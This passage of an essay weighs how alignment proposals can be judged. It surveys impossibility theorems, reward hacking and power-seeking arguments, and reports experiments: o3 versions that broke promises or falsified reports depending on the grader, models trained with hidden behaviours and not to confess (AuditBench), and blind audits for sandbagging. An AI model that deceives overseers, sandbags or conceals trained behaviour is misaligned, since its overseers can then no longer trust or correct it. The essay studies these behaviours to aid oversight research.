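The reply is right about using the list as a pass mark. Carroll's question works because astronomers have measured the answer and the standard theory passes. In alignment, the Conjecture researcher quoted earlier thought every existing proposal failed, including those of established researchers, so failing can't be a reason to turn away newcomers in particular.

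Another commenter in the thread went further and put the chance that someone who doesn't understand the basic structure of the problem has found a useful solution at "nil". A patent examiner can be that confident about perpetual motion because it would violate the laws of thermodynamics, but the commenter cited no comparable law. Liam Price's proof shows that people without such understanding can now produce useful results in mathematics, though other people could check his proof more easily than anyone can check an alignment proposal.

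The questions are useful even if nobody knows the right answers. An author who has never wondered whether an AI might behave well only while it is weak will learn something by trying to answer, and one who has thought about it can say so in a paragraph. A reader can check that this paragraph is there without having a solution to compare it with, as with the one Carroll looked for in papers that did without dark matter.

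## How much settled knowledge alignment has

Alignment researchers have theorems, general arguments and experiments that might let them rule out proposals, as thermodynamics does for patent examiners. To be used this way, a result has to pass four tests, all of which conservation of energy passes. Somebody must have proved it or measured it repeatedly, and its assumptions must hold for AI systems that people build. Specialists must also agree on it, and it must let them identify which proposals will fail before anyone tries them.

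### Theorems about arbitrary programs

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program has a given behavior, such as always answering honestly. The theorem covers any behavior that some programs have and others lack, but not properties of the code itself. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies this to AI and concludes that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary model meets a given standard for its outputs.

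*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof. Adapted to alignment, the proof assumes a perfect alignment checker, a program A that everyone agrees is aligned, and any other program X with an input w. A new program first runs X on w, discards the result, and then behaves exactly like A. If X eventually finishes, the new program is aligned, because it does whatever A does. If X runs forever, the new program never responds. A checker that counts a program that never responds as misaligned would therefore reveal whether X finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every X and w. If the checker counts such a program as aligned, the same argument works with a misaligned program in place of A.

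The theorem is about arbitrary programs, and nobody has to build an arbitrary program. Whether an arbitrary program adds two numbers correctly is also undecidable, yet engineers design adding circuits and prove that they work. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) similarly warns against reading the theorem as a claim about every particular case. Melo and colleagues themselves want developers to build the guarantee into an AI's architecture, including a limit that forces it to stop after finitely many steps, instead of trying to impose alignment on a finished model.

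A checker can also leave some cases undecided. Rice's theorem allows a checker that never passes an unsafe program but fails to pass some safe ones. A filter that worked this way would make wrong rejections but no wrong acceptances. The theorem doesn't settle whether anyone can build a useful checker of this kind for advanced AI.

A language model that always stops after a fixed number of words accepts a finite number of prompts, so a checker with a clear standard could in principle try every one. The difficulty is the number of prompts, not undecidability. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 100 words or fragments.

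A researcher can safely reject a proposal for an infallible checker that works on every possible program, just as a patent examiner rejects a perpetual-motion machine. But a proposal to train one model in a particular way and then look for faults in it is much less ambitious, so the same grounds for rejection don't apply.

### When a proxy reward can't be hacked

Developers often train an AI by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries things and a reward function scores the results. They can seldom write down everything they want, so they use a proxy, a simpler reward they hope will lead to the same behaviour. Sometimes the system raises its proxy score while doing worse at the real task, which researchers call reward hacking. In a well-known case, a boat in a racing game went round in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the course.

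Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of when this can happen. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward it earns on average. A proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies, π and π′, in opposite orders:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) but J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

If no such pair exists, raising the proxy score can never make the true result worse.

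Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point. A proxy that gives 1 point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot simply chooses a set of rooms to clean. Whenever this proxy scores one set above another, the difference is at least 1 point. The kitchen is worth only 1 point to the owner, so including it can at most make the two sets equally valuable to the owner.

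The guarantee disappears if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the kitchen earns 0 from the two-room proxy and 1 from the true reward. A robot that tosses a coin and cleans the attic if it lands heads averages 0.5 on both. The proxy ranks the coin-tossing robot higher, even though the owner would prefer the one that cleans the kitchen.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when every randomised policy is available, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. The average reward is a weighted sum of how often the system takes each action in each situation, so if a proxy meets neither condition, some small change in the policy will raise one average reward and lower the other. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't help, because small changes are still possible among them. But if the list of policies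 is finite, there is always an unhackable proxy that isn't just a copy of the true reward.

This theorem comes closer to thermodynamics than Rice's theorem does, because it covers every environment with finitely many situations and actions. But it doesn't show that reward hacking will happen. In the robot's house, the hackable two-room proxy is nearly harmless, since a robot that maximises it cleans at least two of the three rooms. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because it counts any excellent behaviour that the proxy undervalues, even if training would never find it. They give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is unlikely to solve climate change in the process.

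*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser definition. It starts from a base policy, such as the way people typically drive, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward when that policy is followed. Hacking then means that optimising the proxy yields a lower true reward than the base policy does. Suppose the owner's present cleaner cleans each room half the time, independently of the others, and so averages 1.5 rooms. The two-room proxy then has a correlation of about 0.8 with the true reward. A robot that maximises the proxy cleans at least two rooms, so it isn't hacking by this definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a proxy repaired by its method can't be hacked in this sense.

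A critic who rejects a proposal because "every proxy is hackable" is therefore relying on the strict definition. The theorem does rule out guaranteeing perfect safety with an imperfect reward and no limits on what the system may do to maximise it. Skalse and colleagues think developers must restrict the available policies, limit how hard the system optimises, or use methods that don't optimise a reward. The theorem can't rule out proposals that do any of these.

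### Impossibility proofs of 2025 and 2026

Some authors have announced much broader results. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that alignment contains a logical contradiction and offers five mathematical proofs that it is impossible. *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025) claims to rule out every computational approach, including debate (in which AIs argue against each other before a judge), interpretability (the study of a network's inner workings), and the use of AI in alignment research. If alignment researchers accepted this result, they could reject nearly every proposal without reading it, but they have continued to work on all three.

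Aaronson's test for arguments that prove too much applies to two of Yao's claims. The first is that safe policies have "measure zero", which means roughly that a policy picked at random has no chance of being safe. A number picked at random between 0 and 10 has no chance of being a whole number either, yet anybody can choose 7. Training isn't a random pick, so the claim doesn't show that developers can't reach a safe policy. The second is that the rules of safety contain more arbitrary information than any feasible network could store. Human brains are finite too, so the same argument seems to imply that no person could behave safely.

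Another claim is that safety training is contradictory because it would need abundant examples of rare disasters. But engineers use physics and simulations to prepare buildings for earthquakes that have never struck the site. Yao's claim that training for capability generally pushes against safety could well be true of some systems, but it may be false of others and has to be measured. The remaining claim is about how hard it is to verify a policy in the worst case, so like Rice's theorem it leaves open whether somebody could design a policy that is easy to verify.

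Narrower results are more useful. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) studies safety filters with limited computing power and training that changes how likely a model's outputs are without making any of them impossible. If such training leaves a harmful answer with a one-in-a-million chance on each request, a million independent requests have about a 63% chance of producing it at least once. Anyone who promises that this training alone will prevent the answer forever is therefore wrong, though the training may make the answer rare.

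The same paper mentions a 2025 proof that no way of combining many people's preferences satisfies a set of natural fairness conditions under realistic limits on learning. Kenneth Arrow published a similar theorem about voting in 1951. Countries still hold elections, but they have to give up one of the conditions, and a developer who wanted an AI to serve many people would have to do the same.

The theorems most like thermodynamics in form concern what every capable agent must contain. In *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, Nayebi (2026) studies what an agent's good performance implies, however its makers built it. He was inspired by Richens and colleagues, who showed in 2025 that any agent that does well enough at every goal in a rich family of multi-step tasks must contain a world model. A world model here is a good estimate of how likely each action is to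 lead to each next state of the agent's environment.

That result would rule out a proposal for an AI that can carry out almost any long plan while having no idea how the world works. But the 2025 proof assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment and never acts at random. Most real AI systems see only part of their environment and sometimes act at random. Knowing that an agent has a world model also isn't enough to predict what it will use the model for.

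### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

Many standard objections rest on two arguments that the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2012. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, acquiring resources and keeping their final goals unchanged.

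If the orthogonality thesis is right, an AI won't become good merely by becoming intelligent. It could understand human morality perfectly and not care about it. This is a strong reply to a newcomer who proposes making an AI clever enough to work out the right thing to do and assumes it will then do it. Some philosophers disagree even with this, because they think nobody can fully understand a moral truth without feeling moved to act on it.

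The thesis is only about what is possible. It gives no reason to think that a bad goal is likely, or that training can't make a good one likely, so it is compatible with a proposal for giving an AI good values.

Instrumental convergence undermines proposals that rely on a harmless-sounding goal. An AI whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. Alex Turner and colleagues proved a formal version in 2021. As Skalse and colleagues summarise it, optimal policies tend to seek power in most environments and for most reward functions.

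A small example shows where "most" comes from. Suppose an AI can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If somebody assigns rewards to the four outcomes at random, there is a 75% chance that the best one requires staying on. If staying on offers 99 outcomes instead of three, the chance is 99%.

But developers don't assign rewards at random, and a developer who gives the highest reward for accepting shutdown changes the result. The theorem also concerns optimal policies, while training usually produces suboptimal ones. The program that steered the boat in circles got a high score without having any concept of a score. Skalse and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had rigorously established Bostrom and others' further claim that power-seeking could turn even a slight error in the reward into a catastrophe.

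Both arguments are useful for finding a missing step in a proposal. If a proposal relies on people being able to correct a very capable AI, a critic can fairly ask why the AI would let them. The author may have an answer, but the critic can't tell from the general argument whether they do.

### Measuring reward-seeking

Experiments can test whether today's training produces the motives that critics worry about. One such motive is reward-seeking, in which a model thinks about what will earn a high reward and acts accordingly. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking. The boat hacked its reward without thinking about what would earn it. A model that would like to cheat on a programming test, but decides against it because the grader would probably notice, is reward-seeking even though it hasn't hacked anything.

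That second model looks perfectly well behaved, which makes reward-seeking hard to detect. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by changing what models believe about their grader, the automated process that scores their work. The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, further trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. They taught one copy that the grader favors single quotation marks in code while users prefer double ones, and taught the other the reverse. If both copies follow the grader, the model can't just be trying to please users.

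For each stylistic choice, they compared how often the two copies made it. Write R₁ for the share of programs with single quotation marks when the grader supposedly likes them, and R₂ for the share when users do. The gap is

Δ = log(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − log(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

A positive gap means the model agrees with the grader. Using log odds keeps the measure sensitive when a choice was already very common or very rare.

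The team first tested the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. In most tests, the method correctly identified whom the model had been trained to please. But on three of the four kinds of coding task, the model trained to please users seemed to lean slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that model's training, partly because the original version already leaned that way.

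They then examined four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at successive stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. For each version they trained 36 altered copies, covering three coding styles and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, though the increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to whatever they read.

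In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. The late version was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read the documents, so the large change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. It then kept its promise almost every time, even though it had also read in the documents that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

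This is good evidence that training can make a model's honesty depend on what it thinks the grader wants, but it comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Other developers have seen related behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that unspoken reasoning about graders grew during the training of Claude Fable 5. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the main experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and didn't find the effect. That was a course project, and Højmark and colleagues warn that a negative result on a new model may only mean that the invented documents didn't work properly. Even so, the finding isn't as well established as a law of physics.

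Researchers are also trying to explain why such traits spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows an equation from evolutionary biology:

change in the average trait = covariance of reinforcement and trait

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and one training step makes each correct answer 20% more likely and each wrong one 20% less likely. If 60% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones are flattering, the share of flattering answers rises from 50% to 52%, although nobody rewarded flattery. The researchers checked the law while training a model on arithmetic problems, and recommend watching for such side effects throughout training.

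Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, introduces a general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test explanations they have mostly debated in words. The team checked the framework on several reinforcement-learning set-ups and models. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

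An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, shows why the variety of training environments could matter. A model can learn a separate trick for each environment or learn to reason about what the grader rewards. Suppose that practising the second skill in one environment gives a fifth as much practice in every other. With one environment, both approaches get equal practice. With 100, each local trick still gets one unit per round, while reasoning about the grader gets 1 + 99 × 0.2, or 20.8. *Physics of RL* calls some of its own assumptions strong and unrealistic. A commenter added that varied training should also favour useful general skills such as arithmetic, which carries over well between tasks and isn't reward-seeking.

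Neither the o3 study nor the new framework justifies rejecting a proposal in advance. The study does undermine one common kind of evidence, a model's good behavior when a grader is watching, because a reward-seeker would behave the same way. If a proposal rests on that evidence, there is good reason to question its author about this and not to rely on the model yet. The framework might one day allow a stronger objection, for example by letting researchers calculate from a description of the training that a bad trait will spread. For now, they need measurements from the system in question, such as how well each skill transfers, so they have to run at least part of the experiment first.

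Against the four tests, the main candidates do as follows.

| Candidate | Proved or repeatedly measured? | Holds for real systems? | Do specialists agree? | What must fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem | Proved | Only for checking arbitrary programs | Yes | An infallible checker for every program |
| Skalse and colleagues' theorem | Proved | Partly, since developers can limit optimisation | On the proof, less on its practical importance | A guarantee that rests only on an imperfect reward |
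| Orthogonality | Argued | Probably | Mostly, in its weak form | "Intelligence alone will make it good" |
| Instrumental convergence | Argued, and proved in idealised cases | Depends on the goals training produces | Mostly, in its weak form | "A harmless goal is enough" |
| Growth of reward-seeking | Measured in one large run, with one failed repetition | Yes, for that run | Too new to tell | Nothing yet |

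### What specialists disagree about

Surveys of alignment researchers are few and small. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI how likely the future is to be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intend. Of the 44 who replied, the median answer was 30%, and answers covered most of the range from 0 to 100%. The survey is too old, and its response rate too low, to show what the field thinks in 2026, but its respondents disagreed far more about this risk than physicists would about whether perpetual motion is possible.

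Two prominent researchers at Anthropic have drawn different lessons from recent progress. In November 2025 Evan Hubinger, who had defended the newcomers' ideas as research topics, published an essay titled *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He thought current models were mostly well aligned, but that the hardest problems, such as supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, were still to come. Two months later Jan Leike argued in another essay that alignment wasn't solved but increasingly looked solvable. Leike put much of his hope in models that people could trust to take over alignment research.

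They agree that the problem is unsolved and that today's models behave fairly well. They differ mainly over how much that behavior tells us about much more capable models, which no existing theorem or experiment can settle. Others are far more pessimistic than either. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (November 2026) argues for the position in its title and calls for closer scrutiny of the field's assumptions and of what else the money could fund.

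*Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) lists Apollo Research's central questions as whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default and whether training against such preferences will fail. Many standard objections assume that the answer to both is yes. Apollo expects problems but still treats these as open research questions. Even the December framework comes with a notice that the broader judgments about its role in reducing risk are those of Apollo's authors, and not necessarily of their co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

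The field may also lack the right concepts. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suspects that the language researchers use to describe models is holding back alignment science. He suggests describing models in terms of the internal computations that influence their actions and that training strengthens or weakens. Robert Mayer's first paper on the conservation of energy failed partly because he measured motion by the wrong quantity. Alignment researchers may similarly have noticed a real regularity but not yet agreed on what to measure.

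### What happened to using AI to align AI

Without settled knowledge, a critic has to rely on judgment. In one well-known example from September 2022, Wentworth put using AI to help align AI on his list of newcomers' bad ideas. The idea already had powerful supporters. A month earlier, OpenAI had made training AI systems to do alignment research one of the three main parts of its plan. In December 2022, Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles and then supplies judgments that would otherwise come from people.

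In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. The project failed, but that isn't much evidence against automating alignment research, because the team had less than a year to try it.

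In 2025 Anthropic built AI agents to look for hidden faults in models, and tested them on a model that researchers had given a secret objective. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. Combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%, which is useful for a first search but far too low for a clean report to prove that a model is safe.

By 2026, alignment researchers routinely used AI. Højmark and colleagues had a language model write about 4,600 documents for each of 24 invented worlds, roughly 110,000 in all, which is more than any team would have written by hand. An OpenAI model wrote the simulation code for *Physics of RL*. In these cases people still chose the question and judged the answer, so the AI did much less than OpenAI had wanted from an automated researcher.

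*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a more ambitious plan at Transluce, a research institute. Steinhardt's team wants to train an AI on a large collection of experiments on another model, reward it for correctly answering questions whose answers people can verify, and then have it answer questions in plain language, such as whether the other model has an objective that it wouldn't admit to. Steinhardt also requires that people have good reason to trust the answers. The standard objection, that the helper may be misaligned too, concerns this requirement.

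Laboratories now use the idea, but nobody has yet shown that it can make a very capable AI safe. The standard objection has held up fairly well, since the late version of o3, which broke its promises when it predicted that the grader would reward results, would be a poor helper. Dismissing the whole idea because of that objection would still have been a mistake, because researchers would have lost the tools that helped them measure the problem.

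## Whether a good alignment proposal can be recognised

Each of the older filters leaves an outsider who is right some way to show it. An inventor can bring a working machine to a doubtful patent office, and a mathematician can offer a proof that anybody can check. A cipher designer has a slower and less certain route, because a cipher can only go on surviving attacks, but after ten years of them the designer no longer depends on anybody's good opinion. Someone whose alignment proposal has been wrongly dismissed needs a test of this sort too.

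### A check that takes minutes

An extreme example came from mathematics in July 2026. The Jacobian conjecture, then 87 years old, is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map never sends two points that are very close together to the same place. The conjecture was, in effect, that the map then never sends any two points to the same place, however far apart.

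Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a counterexample using the AI model Claude Fable 5. He announced it on X in a post that Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* quotes in its headline. His map takes three numbers x, y and z to three others:

- first: (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- second: y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- third: 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Terence Tao called this "an extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). A computer algebra program confirms that the determinant is −2 everywhere. It then remains to check that the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0), which takes a pencil and a few minutes. At the second point xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, and the first of the three new numbers is

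(−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

John Baez, who wrote the crackpot index, posted these instructions on July 20 and added that a number of people had already followed them (Baez 2026). Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map with the proof-checking program Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the same day. Alpöge was not an outsider, but the check would have worked just as well if a stranger had proposed the map.

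Finding the map was far harder. The determinant of a map this complicated could have more than a thousand terms besides the constant, and all of them have to cancel, so Tao thought brute force was highly unlikely to find one. He also worked through an explanation of why the map works, though nobody needed it to see that the conjecture was false. A typical cubic polynomial is a product of three linear factors, so it can be written as a linear factor times a quadratic one in three ways, which is why the map sends three points to the same place.

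The check was quick partly because a single counterexample refutes a claim about every map. If the conjecture had been true, it would have needed a proof, which would probably have taken much longer to check. Critics of alignment proposals also have the easier job, because they need to demonstrate only one break.

### Is judging easier than producing?

In *alignment mvp* (2022), Jan Leike proposed that people might not have to solve all of alignment themselves. They could aim for a "minimal viable product", an AI aligned and capable enough to make further progress on the problem. The plan depends on being able to tell this AI's good ideas from its bad ones, which alignment researchers argued about on LessWrong under *A minimal viable product for alignment*.

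John Wentworth objected that selecting proposals that look good to a reviewer also selects proposals that fool the reviewer. Paul Christiano, who had helped pioneer training AI on human feedback, replied that the difficulty of judging an answer depends on the subject. In mathematics, physics and computer science, he said, recognising a good answer is much easier than producing one, while some other fields depend entirely on complicated judgments. He put alignment somewhere in the middle. Wentworth thought that judging is easy only in fields with exact formulations of what they study, which alignment doesn't have yet. Christiano answered that people can recognise a good formulation more easily than they can invent one.

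Wentworth then argued that only a small fraction of the possible ten-page documents that look like good alignment proposals to a human reader would also be good, because each extra condition shrinks such a huge collection exponentially. Another commenter illustrated this with a hypothetical 2²⁰⁰ persuasive proposals, of which 2¹⁰⁰ are correct. The commenter supposed that after five years of thought, only 2¹⁵⁰ proposals would still persuade Christiano. Even then, only about one in a thousand trillion of those would be correct.

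Like some of the claimed breakthroughs on Aaronson's list, this argument proves too much. Nearly every possible document that looks like a proof at a glance is wrong, yet mathematicians write correct proofs because they don't pick documents at random. Christiano noted that the argument would apply to human authors too, and suggested thinking instead about delegating the work to sociopaths. Wentworth replied that human authors can see how they reached their conclusions, and that faking a whole line of thought is harder for a person than faking its result. He doubted that this would protect anyone from an AI that thinks very differently from us.

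So the counting argument is a good warning against training an AI to produce whatever reviewers approve, but a much weaker reason to distrust a newcomer who sincerely believes in a proposal. As someone else in the discussion observed, people make honest mistakes, but nobody has selected those mistakes for looking safe. This defence of newcomers is weaker in 2026 than it was in 2022, because a sincere newcomer may have got the idea from a chatbot trained partly on human approval.

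### The argument about AES

Leike said that if judging proposals weren't easier than producing them, anyone with a good one would struggle to convince other people. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, instead expected people to be convinced too easily, because they trust informal arguments that contain hidden flaws. He cited the histories of philosophy and cryptography. He also asked how anyone would know when it was safe to stop looking for flaws and switch the AI on.

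Christiano saw "basically no question" that good cryptosystems are easier to recognise than to generate. He said the same about attacks, formal definitions of security, and arguments that a definition is inadequate.

Dai answered with the example of AES. He guessed that learning what a good cipher is, including finding all the attacks it has to withstand, had taken perhaps ten times as much effort as then designing AES. Even now nobody can prove AES secure or list every possible attack on it, so he thought people still can't really recognise a good cipher. If they ever learned how, he thought, finding one would be trivial compared with all the earlier work.

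Dai and Christiano were partly measuring different things. Christiano compared the effort of judging a design with the effort of producing one. Dai added up the decades of effort cryptographers had put into learning how to judge designs. His one-tenth is a guess, and the two kinds of effort are hard to separate, since people learned what makes a good cipher largely by designing bad ones. But the effort of learning how to judge matters more for alignment, because cryptographers have already done most of theirs.

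Christiano is clearly right that attacks are easier to check than to find. Claude's attack on HAWK took days to find and hours to confirm. Recognising a sound cipher is harder than checking an attack, because people become confident in a cipher only by searching for attacks and failing to find one.

Christiano also thought that many of cryptography's failures came from fairly obvious gaps, which people would have worked on if AI had made the labour cheap. This looks more plausible now, because *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* reports that AI models can combine known attacks into real new ones, apparently without detailed human guidance.

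Dai was right that nobody has a usable proof of AES's security. Bernstein (2022), correcting Baez, pointed out that a proof of the minimum resources needed to attack AES-128 exists in principle, but that nobody knows whether any such proof is short enough to be useful. Banks are right to rely on AES anyway, because recognising a good design well enough to use it doesn't require certainty.

Dai's last step is the weakest. A perfect test doesn't always make the search trivial. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture took 87 years to find, though anyone could have checked it in minutes. Dai may be right about ciphers, because specialists can produce plausible designs fairly easily and a good share of them might pass. A perfect test for alignment proposals would nearly solve the problem if sound proposals are common among plausible ones, but if they are rare, someone would still have to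 come up with one.

Leike thought it unlikely that unaided people could reject every bad proposal, even if they were allowed to miss some good ones. He was more optimistic about a weaker claim, that people with AI assistance could judge proposals better than they could produce them with the same assistance. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he wrote that evaluation is easier than generation in many domains, including alignment research.

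People can judge some parts of alignment research more reliably than others. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on the right answer, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree. Evaluating Claude's attack on weakened AES involves both. Checking whether the attack was correct was a crisp task, though a slow one. Judging how much it matters is fuzzier, and a contributor to the mailing-list thread *Anthropic A.I. Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms* called the attack real but "not a big deal".

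Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, think alignment has an unusual number of fuzzy tasks, because researchers can't safely put a dangerous AI in charge of something important and see what it does. Researchers have to run other tests and judge how much the results mean. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* similarly argued that developers can ultimately measure an AI's capabilities by something as objective as revenue, but can only use fallible human judgment to decide whether it is aligned.

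### The builder and the breaker

The easiest test to run doesn't require an AI. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, described it in its 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. One person, the builder, proposes a way to train an AI. Another, the breaker, describes how the training could go as planned and still produce a bad result. The builder then changes the proposal, and they repeat the process.

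The report's example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras. The AI may know things the cameras don't show, for instance that a thief has taken the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The builder wants the AI to answer truthfully when asked whether the diamond is still there. The first proposal is to train it on cases where people know the right answer and hope that it will also be truthful in the others.

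The breaker replies that the AI might instead learn to say whatever a person watching the cameras would believe. The cameras are right in every training case, so this AI gets the same perfect score as a truthful one. The two give different answers only when a thief fools the cameras, which is when the answer matters. The builder might respond by giving the people who label the training cases better instruments. Then the AI could learn to say what those people would believe, and the breaker only has to describe a theft that fools them too.

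A failure in this game shows that the proposal can't guarantee a truthful AI, because the training score doesn't distinguish the truthful AI from the other one. It doesn't show which of the two the training would produce. Experiments could test that, and someone who would settle for a method that usually works may reasonably want to run them. A pass shows only that the breaker couldn't think of a counterexample, so its strength as evidence depends on the breaker's skill.

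The game is still much better than a standard objection such as "the AI may be misaligned", because the breaker has to describe a particular case, which an author with no reputation can answer in a paragraph. The breaker's objection also doesn't depend on the limitations of today's models, because it concerns which behaviours earn the same score.

### Models with planted flaws

Researchers can also test a method by training a model to have a known flaw and seeing whether the method finds it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country. Some versions learned the behaviour from sample conversations and others from invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them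 not to confess, using a gentler method for half and a tougher one for the rest.

An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
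| Chat, plus summaries of conversations from Petri, another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that makes the model continue raw text | about 35% |
| The same text tool, with a second AI writing the prompts | 58.0% |

The right tool could greatly improve detection. One behaviour was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally, and the investigator rarely discovered it through chat. Another tool had the model write the user's side of a conversation, with a second AI again supplying varied prompts. The model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, the investigator found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on the versions with gentler training against confession.

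This is the closest thing alignment has to a patent inventor's test bench for someone who has a new way to detect hidden flaws. The models, the investigator and the right answers are all public. This test can't evaluate a proposal for giving an AI good values in the first place.

A method's failure on the benchmark is a good reason not to rely on it yet, but the idea behind it may still be sound. The text tool added nothing when the investigator had to write its own prompts, and in two-thirds of those runs the investigator never used it. Yet the idea behind it was the basis of the best tool in the study, so a critic would have been wrong to reject the idea because of those runs.

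Passing a test can also be misleading. The tools' average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The best tool reached 86.6% on the easiest group, so testing only those models would have made the problem look nearly solved. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

A clean report on a single model is also weak evidence. By the formula used earlier for ciphers, a clean report from an investigator that finds 58% of flaws multiplies the odds that the model is sound by about 2.4. If the investigator finds 22.2%, the factor is about 1.3. Both figures assume that the investigator never accuses a sound model, which is unlikely when it always makes ten guesses.

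Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be unusually easy to audit, because this kind of narrow training leaves traces that a flaw arising from ordinary training might not leave.

### Blind audits

Every model in AuditBench had something wrong with it, but a real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested people under that condition. A model sandbags when it hides how capable it is, for example by deliberately doing badly on a test for dangerous abilities. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a second team had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how many there were.

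After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly. They caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless models, which the first team had given odd but benign habits such as overusing double negatives. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they found the other sandbagger but still classified only two models correctly.

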